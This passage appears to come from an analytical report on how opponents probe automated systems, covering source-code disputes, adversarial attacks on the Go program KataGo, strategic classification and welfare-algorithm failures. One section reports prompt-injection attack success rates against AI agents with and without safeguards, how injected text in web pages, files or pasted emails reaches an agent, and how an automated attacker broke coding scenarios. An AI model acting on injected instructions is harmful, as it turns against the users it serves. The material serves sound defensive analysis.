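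Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company behind the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele and testified for the prosecution, argued that the defence didn't need its source code. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the program has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He said that more than 30 validation studies and publications already covered the software and that outsiders could test it online. The company offered to let a defence expert see the code under supervision and on video, with only pen and paper for notes and an automatic $1 million fine for a breach. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he couldn't properly inspect a program without running it.

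Testing has advantages over reading source code. A reader can find a strange function without knowing whether it ever affects a result. Matthews and colleagues had to run FST to measure the effect of one such function. Documents filed by Cybergenetics cite a Pennsylvania appeals court, which accepted that scientists can validate a program without its source code being public. The prosecution later asked the New Jersey court to reconsider a ruling in Pickett's favour. According to Cybergenetics, it made the stronger claim that testing, not code review, had revealed the known problems in FST and in STRmix, a competing program.

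Before that ruling, Upturn (2020), a technology-policy group that supported Pickett, argued that programmers can implement a sound method badly and that validation studies only partly address this risk. TrueAllele's studies also predated the version used on Pickett's evidence. A change made after validation, like the one in FST, can introduce a fault that the earlier study could not have detected.

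Even a study of the current version can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one sample in a thousand, a test on 439 samples has only about a 36% chance of including an affected sample, and the tester must still recognise that something is wrong. FST's function affected far more samples than that. But when Matthews and colleagues compared the mixtures with people who had contributed to them, the function changed the reported strength of support in only 2.9% of comparisons, so a tester who looked only at the reported categories would have seen little difference. A defendant has good reason to ask for both code review and testing, because the review can show where to test and the tests can show how much a fault matters.

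The New Jersey court sided with Pickett in February 2021, holding that a defendant who shows a particular need can get the source code and development records of such software under a protective order. The court told judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other factors specific to the case. It cited an earlier New Jersey case in which reviewers found significant errors in a breathalyser's code.

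The court also relied on FST and STRmix, but this part of its reasoning is weaker. It wrote that the review of FST had shown the software to be unreliable, a stronger conclusion than the measured effects support. It also wrote that analysts who examined STRmix's code in 2015 had found errors that led to misleading results, but it did not give the number of affected cases in its summary. STRmix (2021) published a response saying that comments about its software in the case were incorrect.

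Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence expert already understood TrueAllele's method from patents and articles. However, understanding FST's published method would not have revealed its extra function, because that function departed from the method.

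### Scores that nobody can check

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether people must find an error at all. The district rated teachers with software that estimated their effect on students' test scores, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The company that made the software kept its code secret, and the district didn't verify the ratings.

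The judge let the teachers' due-process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. They didn't have to prove any particular score was wrong, which they could hardly have done without the code. He also suggested that the company could keep its secrets and that the right remedy was to stop the district from using the scores for such decisions.

This reasoning makes secrecy itself a risk for a public agency. An agency with a low error rate and a secret formula may win most appeals and still lose the right to use the system. But the judge relied on the constitutional duty of public bodies to give people a fair process. Private insurers and employers don't owe their customers or staff the same duty, so their opponents usually need a contract or a statute to support their case.

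### Why the evidence is hard to get

Cen and colleagues describe a problem that arises before most of these disputes are decided. A party must show why it needs evidence before a court will order the other side to produce it, but the facts that would show this are often in the evidence itself. Pickett could partly avoid the problem because a court had already ordered disclosure of FST's code in another case. The first opponent to expose a fault therefore makes the next request easier, even against a different company.

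The paper identifies seven advantages that companies building or using AI have over those who challenge it. The table lists these advantages with examples, mostly from the cases above.

| Advantage | What the challenger may lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A way to run the system on new inputs | Adams's objection that he couldn't run TrueAllele's code |
| Data | The records behind the system | Idaho's 733 usable records |
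| Documentation | Evidence of design decisions | New York's undisclosed change to FST |
| Logs | A record of what the system did in use | Canadian visa spreadsheets that staff deleted daily |
| Expertise | Specialists who can find a fault | Adams, who had also reviewed FST and STRmix |
| Compute | Enough processing power for large tests | The cost of retraining a model to reproduce its behaviour |
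| Infrastructure | Tools and a place to run them | Publishers' searches on machines that OpenAI provided |

In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. Partway through the search, one machine lost the lawyers' programs and search results, and each side blamed the other. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work. The lawyers' access to the data was of limited use because they did not control the machines that held it.

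Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release its full source code might provide internal test results or supervised access for testing. They want courts to start with what a party needs to prove and ask what access is enough to prove it. In *Lokken*, where the claim concerned who made the decisions, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents but not source code.

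### When the system is a language model

Source code is less useful to an opponent when the system is a large language model. Anyone with Idaho's formula could recalculate K.C.'s budget and get the same result. A language model's code mostly describes how to multiply very large tables of numbers. No line in it corresponds to a diagnosis such as diabetes, and the numbers are no easier to interpret. If the model gave too little weight to a diagnosis, an expert could study the code for months without finding out.

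Other parts of the system would still be readable. An agency that used a language model to set care hours would have to give it written instructions and choose which records to include. If the instructions left out cerebral palsy, the omission would be as easy to find as the one in Arkansas, and probably easier to explain to a judge.

To learn how the model itself treats a diagnosis, an opponent would need to run it many times. She could submit a set of case files twice, once with diabetes and once without it, and compare the results. If the model denies care in 10% of files of one kind and 15% of the other, she would need about 680 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent samples and the usual statistical standards. She can't run this test with only her own denial letter, because it requires access to the model and money for computing.

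A model may also give different outputs for the same input. Suppose it wrongly denies a certain claim in 5% of runs. If the insurer reruns the case once, it has a 95% chance of getting the right answer, so the rerun is very weak evidence of what happened the first time. Even with 20 attempts, the claimant has a 36% chance of never reproducing the error. But the variation could also help her. If the model approves the same file in seven runs out of ten, the decision depended partly on chance, and she can call it arbitrary without proving which answer was correct.

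Cen and colleagues note that a company may have updated or withdrawn the model by the time a dispute begins, which can make it impossible to rerun the case. The best evidence is then a log made at the time of the decision that records the exact input, output, model version and settings. Logs can contain other people's private information, so companies have a legitimate reason to object to keeping or sharing them. In the *Times* case, the court ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds.

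A company that keeps no logs makes its errors harder to find, as Axon did by not saving Draft One's first drafts. But a company that has no logs and has since replaced the model can't show that a disputed decision was sound.

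## Opponents who choose the inputs

In the Idaho lawsuit, the questionnaire's publisher feared that people who saw the scoring pages would learn which answers to give. A claimant who knows how a system scores her can look for its past mistakes and can also change what she submits. The system's record on ordinary cases may then be a poor guide to how it handles hers.

Suppose an AI system approves bills for an insurer and makes mistakes on only one type, which accounts for one bill in 10,000. Each mistake costs $5,000, so the average loss is 50 cents per bill. A dishonest supplier who discovers the weakness can submit only bills of that type, and each one costs the insurer $5,000.

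Write L(x) for the loss the system causes on input x. The expected loss in ordinary use is

E[L(x)], with x drawn from D

where D is the fixed distribution of ordinary inputs. The worst loss an opponent can cause with one input is

max L(x), over all x in A

where A is the set of inputs he can reach. The first formula weights each input by how often it occurs, so rare failures hardly count. The second ignores frequency altogether. In the example, the two values are $0.50 and $5,000.

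The insurer can reduce the second value by correcting the system or by shrinking A. If it accepts the unusual bills only from hospitals it has a contract with, the supplier can't exploit the weakness, even though the system is no more accurate.

The maximum is an upper limit on the damage one input can do. An opponent may run out of attempts before he finds the most damaging input, and he will prefer the one that gains him most, even if another would hurt the insurer more.

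### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

Go is a good test of whether excellent average performance protects a system, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and the rules limit the moves an opponent can make. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

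The researchers trained a second program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The first opponent in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of its games against the Go program KataGo with search turned off. Without search, KataGo still plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

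The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new opponent against the corrected version. This opponent tricked KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

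Both opponents beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This weakness did not show in KataGo's results against strong players.

The ring strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the opponent had never trained on. Finding the weakness took a lot of computing power, but human experts learned the strategy by studying the games and then consistently beat several of these programs without a computer's help.

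### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developer responded by changing its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions that showed the ring strategy, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then resumed training the opponent, this time against the retrained KataGo. The opponent's win rate rose from 0% to as high as 92%, using 8% of the compute the defence had used. Another opponent found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but a further variant of the ring strategy still beat the May 2024 version more than half the time.

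The researchers also tried a more thorough defence, in which they trained KataGo against an opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version could beat the opponents from every earlier round. But a fresh opponent, which had never played the intermediate versions, learned to beat it using less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo.

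| KataGo version | Opponent's strategy | Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, corrected for early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| December 2023, trained on example positions | Giveaway | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on example positions | New ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | New ring variant | 65,536 | 56% |
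| After nine rounds | Ring variant from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring variant from a fresh opponent | 512 | 81% |

A third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. The ring strategy beat that program too, so the original network's design wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions it wouldn't aim for.

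The defences cut the best ring strategy's win rate from over 95% to 65% at 4,096 positions per move, and new opponents had more trouble when KataGo searched deeply. But the protection carried over poorly between variants that a human finds nearly identical and equally easy to defend against. Anyone who had tested the final version only against the eight earlier opponents would have concluded that the problem was solved.

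The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, an advantage many real opponents lack. In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than most systems because it only has to handle legal moves. A system that reads documents has to handle anything an outsider can write.

### Rules that people pay to satisfy

A Go opponent can make strange moves without giving anything up, but most people who change their inputs lose something by doing so. A spammer who removes the link from his message, for example, also removes the reason for sending it. Two lines of research treat this as a game between someone who sets a rule and someone who accepts a loss to get past it.

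The older one is *adversarial classification*, after a 2004 paper of that name by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as spam and legitimate mail, and the adversary spends money or effort disguising bad cases as good ones. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out that early work of this kind assumed one side's gain is the other's loss. That assumption fits spam but not college admissions, where the college and a good student both benefit if she gets in.

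In *strategic classification*, a player called Jury publishes a rule f, which gives each input the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change the input x to another one, Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). The correct answer for the original input is h(x). The payoffs are

Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

Jury wants to classify the original inputs correctly but sees only the altered ones. Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so he changes a rejected input only if he can reach an accepted one for less than 2. Since Jury moves first, she should choose the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded, which is often not the rule that was most accurate on past data.

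Hardt and colleagues give the example of a college that finds students do better if their parents own many books. If it used this in admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

How easily Jury can find the best rule depends on the costs. If each state has its own price and Contestant pays the difference, as with books, an efficient algorithm can get as close as she likes to the best possible accuracy. With arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. No efficient algorithm can find such a rule unless P and PLS, two classes of computational problems, are the same.

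These results concern the hardest cases, and a rough answer can still be useful. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of how much effort gaming took were somewhat wrong.

### A billing threshold

Suppose an insurer pays hospitals an extra $2,000 for each patient whose severity score is at least 60 out of 100. A hospital has 1,000 patients, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Care does become more expensive at a score of 60, so at first the rule is right about every patient, and the hospital collects the supplement for 400 of them.

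The hospital's billing staff then discover that they can raise a score by recording old, minor conditions that don't affect the patient's care. Each added point takes $100 of staff time, so the hospital profits from doing this for any patient less than 20 points short of the threshold. It now collects the supplement for another 200 patients, and the rule misclassifies 20% of all patients. The insurer pays an extra $400,000. These 200 patients need ten extra points on average, so the hospital spends about half of that money on paperwork and keeps the rest.

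The insurer could raise the threshold to 80. Padding would no longer be profitable for patients below 60 but still would be for those between 60 and 80, so the rule would again classify every patient correctly. This is the theory's solution when costs work this way. However, the hospital would now spend about $200,000 padding the records of 200 patients who already deserved the supplement.

The higher threshold also assumes that every hospital pads. If half the patients are in hospitals that don't, the insurer wrongly pays for 100 patients in the hospitals that pad when the threshold is 60, and wrongly refuses to pay for 100 patients in the honest ones when it is 80. At 70, it makes 50 mistakes of each kind. The error rate is 10% in all three cases, so the threshold only determines how the losses are divided between the insurer and the honest hospitals.

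It would be better to raise the cost of padding without raising the cost of honest claims. The insurer could count a condition only if the record shows treatment for it this year. If this raised the cost of padding to $200 per point, staff would pad only for patients within ten points of the threshold. With every hospital padding and the threshold back at 60, the error rate would fall from 20% to 10%. An honest claim would cost about the same, since the treatment is already in the record.

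### Gaming, improvement and better presentation

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that give someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules. By this definition, a hospital that records irrelevant conditions is gaming, but one that invents a diagnosis is committing fraud. In both cases the hospital changes the rule's answer but not the correct answer.

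Honest improvement changes both the input and the quality it is meant to measure. If a student hears that the college counts books, reads a hundred of them and becomes a better student, the college should want to admit her. The basic model of strategic classification can't represent this, because it evaluates the college's decision against the student's original state. Admitting her would count as a mistake if she wasn't good enough before she started reading.

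A third possibility is that a valid claim was badly presented. Suppose a patient's true severity is 65, but the first bill showed 55 because a nurse left out a condition that doctors were treating. Once the billing staff learn what the insurer looks for, they include the condition, and the rule's answer changes from wrong to right. Some of the successful Medicare Advantage appeals probably involved claims like this.

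Padding a record and correcting an omission can look identical in the insurer's data, because either might raise a score from 55 to 65. An insurer that sees scores rise after it publishes a rule therefore can't tell how much of the increase is gaming. To find out, it would have to compare a sample of the records with the patients' actual condition.

Organisations often say they keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy, but they consider it unreliable, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Secrecy also hurts people with valid claims, who don't know what evidence to supply.

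### Safeguards around AI agents

An AI agent often has to read material written by strangers, so opponents can choose part of its input through prompt injection. Developers try to make the model resist these attacks and also put safeguards around it. Anthropic combines two main kinds of safeguard in what it calls auto mode. *Probes* are small detectors that inspect web pages, files and other incoming material before the model acts on it. A separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions before they take effect.

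The most quoted figures on how well safeguards work are for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Anthropic tested it in 129 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. With extended thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Attackers succeeded at least once in 81 environments (62.8%) without safeguards and in five (3.9%) with them.

In July, Anthropic reported that 3.7% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in the same 129 environments without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on.

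Much of that result was due to the safeguards. Auto mode also cut the successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from about 406 to one. Without protection, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. If auto mode let through the same proportion of those, we would expect about 0.1 successes, and a test of this size would show none roughly nine times in ten. The zero therefore doesn't show that auto mode works better with Opus 5 than with Opus 4.8.

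The result also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the 129 environments were a random sample of the ones agents meet in practice, the result would be compatible with attackers breaking up to about 2.3% of them. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic reused attacks that professional attackers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Nobody revised an attack after seeing auto mode block it. After its first retraining, KataGo also had a perfect record against the opponent that the retraining was designed to stop.

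How much safeguards help depends on their quality. In November 2025, the original safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. According to VentureBeat, Meta has reported that a classifier and an automated auditor together cut successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat also warns that companies building their own products on Anthropic's models don't automatically get its product safeguards. The attack rates measured without safeguards are therefore the relevant ones for those companies.

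### Browser, coding and desktop use

Safeguards helped Opus 4.8 much more in the browser than in other kinds of work. The table gives Anthropic's results with extended thinking on.

| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 0.5% | 81, 5 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
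| Desktop | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |

In one desktop scenario, none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one did with them. That difference could easily be chance, so the increase from seven to eight scenarios doesn't mean that safeguards made the model more vulnerable.

Some of the differences come from the work itself. A browser agent reads pages that anyone may have written, and Anthropic notes that it can also open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. A coding agent confined to one project usually meets less outside text and can do less harm. The browser agent therefore has a larger set A of reachable inputs and a larger possible loss L. An operator can reduce both without changing the model by limiting what the agent reads and requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

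But the tests also used different attackers. In the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that people had written against another model. In the other two, an automated tool called Shade refined its attacks on the test scenarios themselves. The table therefore can't show which kind of work is safest.

Two tests of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gave opposite results on whether the model is more vulnerable in desktop use or in coding. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases in desktop use and 0.3% in coding. With Shade, 0.07% of attempts succeeded in desktop use and 9.26% in coding.

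The coding figure is high because the older Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers in this test. Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 when another Anthropic classifier blocks a request that might help with cyberattacks. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of Opus 4.8's answers, but none succeeded against the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cyberattacks had therefore put a more vulnerable model in Fable 5.1's place. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

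The same document shows how quickly a good result can become outdated. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In July, the older version succeeded on 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5. In September, the new one succeeded on 90.93% and broke all 40 scenarios, up from 13. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the September tests, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since it practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each.

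Probes cut the new attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% but did not stop the attacker completely in any scenario. If all scenarios were equally hard to attack, the attacker would need five or six tries on average, where one had usually been enough. That delay helps only if someone notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker.

Safeguards also have to cover the route an attack takes. Opus 5.5 does well on prompt-injection tests, but its system card reports that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists text pasted into user messages as one area where the model's behaviour has changed. When a user pastes in a stranger's email, the stranger's words become part of the user's message, and a probe that inspects only web pages and files would not check them.

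## What a found error costs and how low the error rate must be

Safeguards and checks stop only some errors before an opponent can use them. How many of the rest an organisation can tolerate depends on what happens when an opponent finds one. Correcting the error is often the smallest burden. The organisation may also have to pay a penalty, such as a fine or a refund. Readers may stop trusting the parts of the work that were right, and if the same mistake could have affected other decisions, the organisation may have to reopen those too.

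### A refund after an outsider's check

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which people on welfare can lose payments if they don't meet obligations such as looking for work. Deloitte's report was likely to have critical readers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether automated processes in the same system had cancelled people's payments lawfully.

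The first errors found in Deloitte's report, finished in July 2025, made people look harder for others. On August 22 a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors from a welfare academic, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. On six different pages, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article by another scholar, Terry Carney, a made-up title. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the press. Five days after sending the list, the same journalist asked the department about the court cases in the report, according to another batch of its emails, *Documents Released Under FOI*.

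The repair took two rounds. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the firm corrected the references and rewrote a faulty summary of the court case *Amato*. The department published the new version in October, then replaced it with a further corrected version in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The first repair had therefore missed some errors, even though everyone involved knew outsiders were checking.

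Deloitte's penalty was to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. That was about 22% of the full fee, which was A$440,000 according to Media Dragon (2025), a blog that reproduced an *Australian Financial Review* article. The department complained that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

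Deloitte said the corrections changed none of its findings, and the department agreed. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a flawed method. Correcting the footnotes can't settle that dispute, because the critic doubted the analysis as well as the citations. By December, the Department of Finance was checking Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service. In November, Fortune had also reported fabricated research in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

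### Losing the parts that were right

Minnesota bans spreading certain deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) to hurt a political candidate or influence an election. When two people sued to block the law, the state's attorney general filed declarations (signed statements of evidence) from two experts. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. His declaration, which he drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, cited two articles that didn't exist and named the wrong authors for a third. The plaintiffs told the court about the errors.

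In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's whole declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She accepted that he had made an innocent mistake and that his points might all be accurate. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also refused to consider a corrected version. Hancock normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software, though their readers have little reason to attack him, and she was particularly troubled that he hadn't done so here.

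The error did Minnesota little harm. The judge admitted the other expert's declaration, and three days later she refused to block the law, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert Over AI Fabrications, Denies Injunction Of Deepfake Law* (2025). An error can do more harm to a party with only one expert. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes a case in Washington State where a plaintiff offered an expert report to oppose summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The court excluded the report because its invented citations made the expert's opinions unreliable.

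A judge in California took a milder view four months after *Kohls*. Music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many records of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, filed a declaration about the right sample size. At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' lawyers said that one of the articles she cited didn't exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

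In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Anthropic's lawyer Ivana Dukanovic explained that a colleague had found a real article through Google, and that she had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. She complained that her firm would have corrected the error if the publishers had raised it when they first noticed it. A colleague would have raised it then, but the publishers had more to gain by waiting for the hearing.

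In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the publishers cited *Kohls* and wanted Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen to strike the whole declaration, but she struck only one paragraph.

| | *Kohls* | *Concord* |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Supplied citations during drafting | Reformatted a citation to an article that a person had found |
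| Faulty references | Two nonexistent articles, and one with the wrong authors | One real article with the wrong title and authors, and two smaller wording errors |
| What the judge excluded | The whole declaration | One paragraph |
| Result of the dispute | Minnesota won the motion anyway | Anthropic had to produce 5 million records, after offering 1 million |

Van Keulen called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but she distinguished the case from *Kohls* because the article existed, the link worked and a human had found the article. The error was in how the declaration described its evidence, whereas some of the evidence in *Kohls* did not exist. A wrong description is easier to remove while keeping the rest of the declaration.

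Even so, she wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the rest of Chen's declaration, and that this was a factor in her decision on the sample. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025) reports that the publishers had asked for 25 million records. Anthropic proposed a 25% margin of error and the publishers proposed 5%, which requires 25 times as many records. At the hearing, both sides' experts accepted that any margin from 10% to 25% would be valid. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, near the low end of that range, which was worse for Anthropic because it required more records. She also weighed the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case, so it isn't clear how many of the extra 4 million records were due to the bad citation.

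The error also led Concord Music (2025) and the other publishers to ask in their response how much Chen had used Claude and whether it had influenced her analysis. They pointed out that the real article supports a range of 10% to 50%, not 25% in particular. The court told Anthropic's lawyers to preserve everything related to the declaration.

### One flaw in every decision

*Amato*, the case that Deloitte's report summarised wrongly, brought down an Australian welfare programme known as Robodebt. From 2015 the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Recipients reported income every fortnight, but the tax records were annual, so the software divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, the software would count her as earning A$1,000 in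 every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that Deanna Amato's debt of about A$2,750 had no lawful basis, because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In the related class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

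Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, software it began using in October 2013 to detect and decide fraud cases. MiDAS could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all its weeks, including weeks when she was out of work and claiming benefits. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find that she had committed fraud, and she would have to repay the money plus a penalty of four times the amount.

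A federal lawsuit led the agency to review 62,784 fraud findings. In 2017 the agency reported that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, or about 70% overall. An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases. The agency repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

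| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | Averaged annual income over fortnights | Averaged quarterly income over weeks, and treated silence as evidence of fraud |
| People or cases | About 433,000 people | 62,784 fraud findings |
| Wrongful share | All debts based on averaging, as a matter of law | About 70% |
| Money repaid | About A$751 million | About $21 million |

The wrongful shares for Michigan and Australia measure different things. Michigan's agency re-examined the cases and decided who had committed fraud. In Australia, the debts were unlawful because the government hadn't proved them, even though some of the people charged probably had been overpaid.

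A single challenge can undo hundreds of thousands of debt decisions if they all depend on the same averaging step. A court that rejects the step in one woman's case has rejected the basis of all the other debts, and the government can then defend them only by finding new evidence in each case. By contrast, a court that corrects a clerk's misreading of one woman's payslip has no reason to doubt anyone else's debt.

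As with the agency's 10,000 benefit claims, the number of opponents makes up for the weakness of each one. Even if only one person in 100,000 has the money, help and persistence to get a court ruling on the method, the chance that at least one of 433,000 people will get one is about 99%.

A challenge has this effect only in a forum whose rulings apply beyond one case. Members of an Australian tribunal had been overturning individual Robodebt demands since 2017. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and they didn't bind anyone in other cases, so the government could accept each loss and continue the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton brought the first test case in the Federal Court, the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it.

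### The break-even error rate

The *break-even error rate* is the error rate at which the expected cost of a system's errors equals the benefit of using it. Suppose that drafting the imaginary 40-claim brief with AI saves the firm $2,000, and that a colleague finds every error and repairs each one for $100. At an error rate of p, repairs cost 40 × p × $100 on average. This equals $2,000 when p is 50%, so the firm gains even if nearly half the claims are wrong.

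Now suppose the brief goes straight to an opponent who finds 80% of the errors, and that the firm loses $40,000 if he finds any, however many there are. If S is the saving, C the cost of being caught, n the number of claims and d the detection probability, the firm breaks even when

C × [1 − (1 − pd)^n] = S

Solving for p gives

p = [1 − (1 − S/C)^(1/n)] / d

With these figures, the break-even error rate is 0.16%, or about one wrong claim in 620. For the same $2,000 saving, that is about a three-hundredth of the previous rate.

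For small error rates, p is roughly S/(ndC), so doubling the number of claims, the detection probability or the cost halves the error rate the firm can tolerate. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Opponent finds every error | 0.13% |
| Opponent finds 20% of errors | 0.64% |
| Being caught costs $5,000 | 1.6% |
| Being caught costs $400,000 | 0.016% |
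| The brief has 10 claims | 0.64% |
| AI saves only $500 | 0.04% |

The $5,000 row matches the fine in *Mata*. At the other extreme, a default judgment could easily cost more than $400,000. Even in the $5,000 row, the break-even rate is well below the 6.57% false-citation rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. If being caught costs less than the $2,000 saving, there is no break-even rate, because the firm still saves money even when an opponent catches it every time. Small fines therefore do little to deter a firm that cares only about its own money.

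The 50% figure for the friendly reader is generous because it assumes he misses nothing. If he catches 80% of errors and each one he misses does $500 of harm, an error costs $180 on average and the break-even rate drops to 28%, still far above 0.16%.

The break-even formula assumes that errors are independent. If they are, the 0.5% error rate used earlier gives the opponent a 15% chance of finding one in this brief. That costs the firm about $5,900 on average, which is about $3,900 more than the $2,000 it saves. But if the errors cluster in one brief out of 50, as in the earlier example, the opponent finds errors in only 2% of briefs. The average cost is then $800 per brief, so the firm gains $1,200 per brief with the same average error rate.

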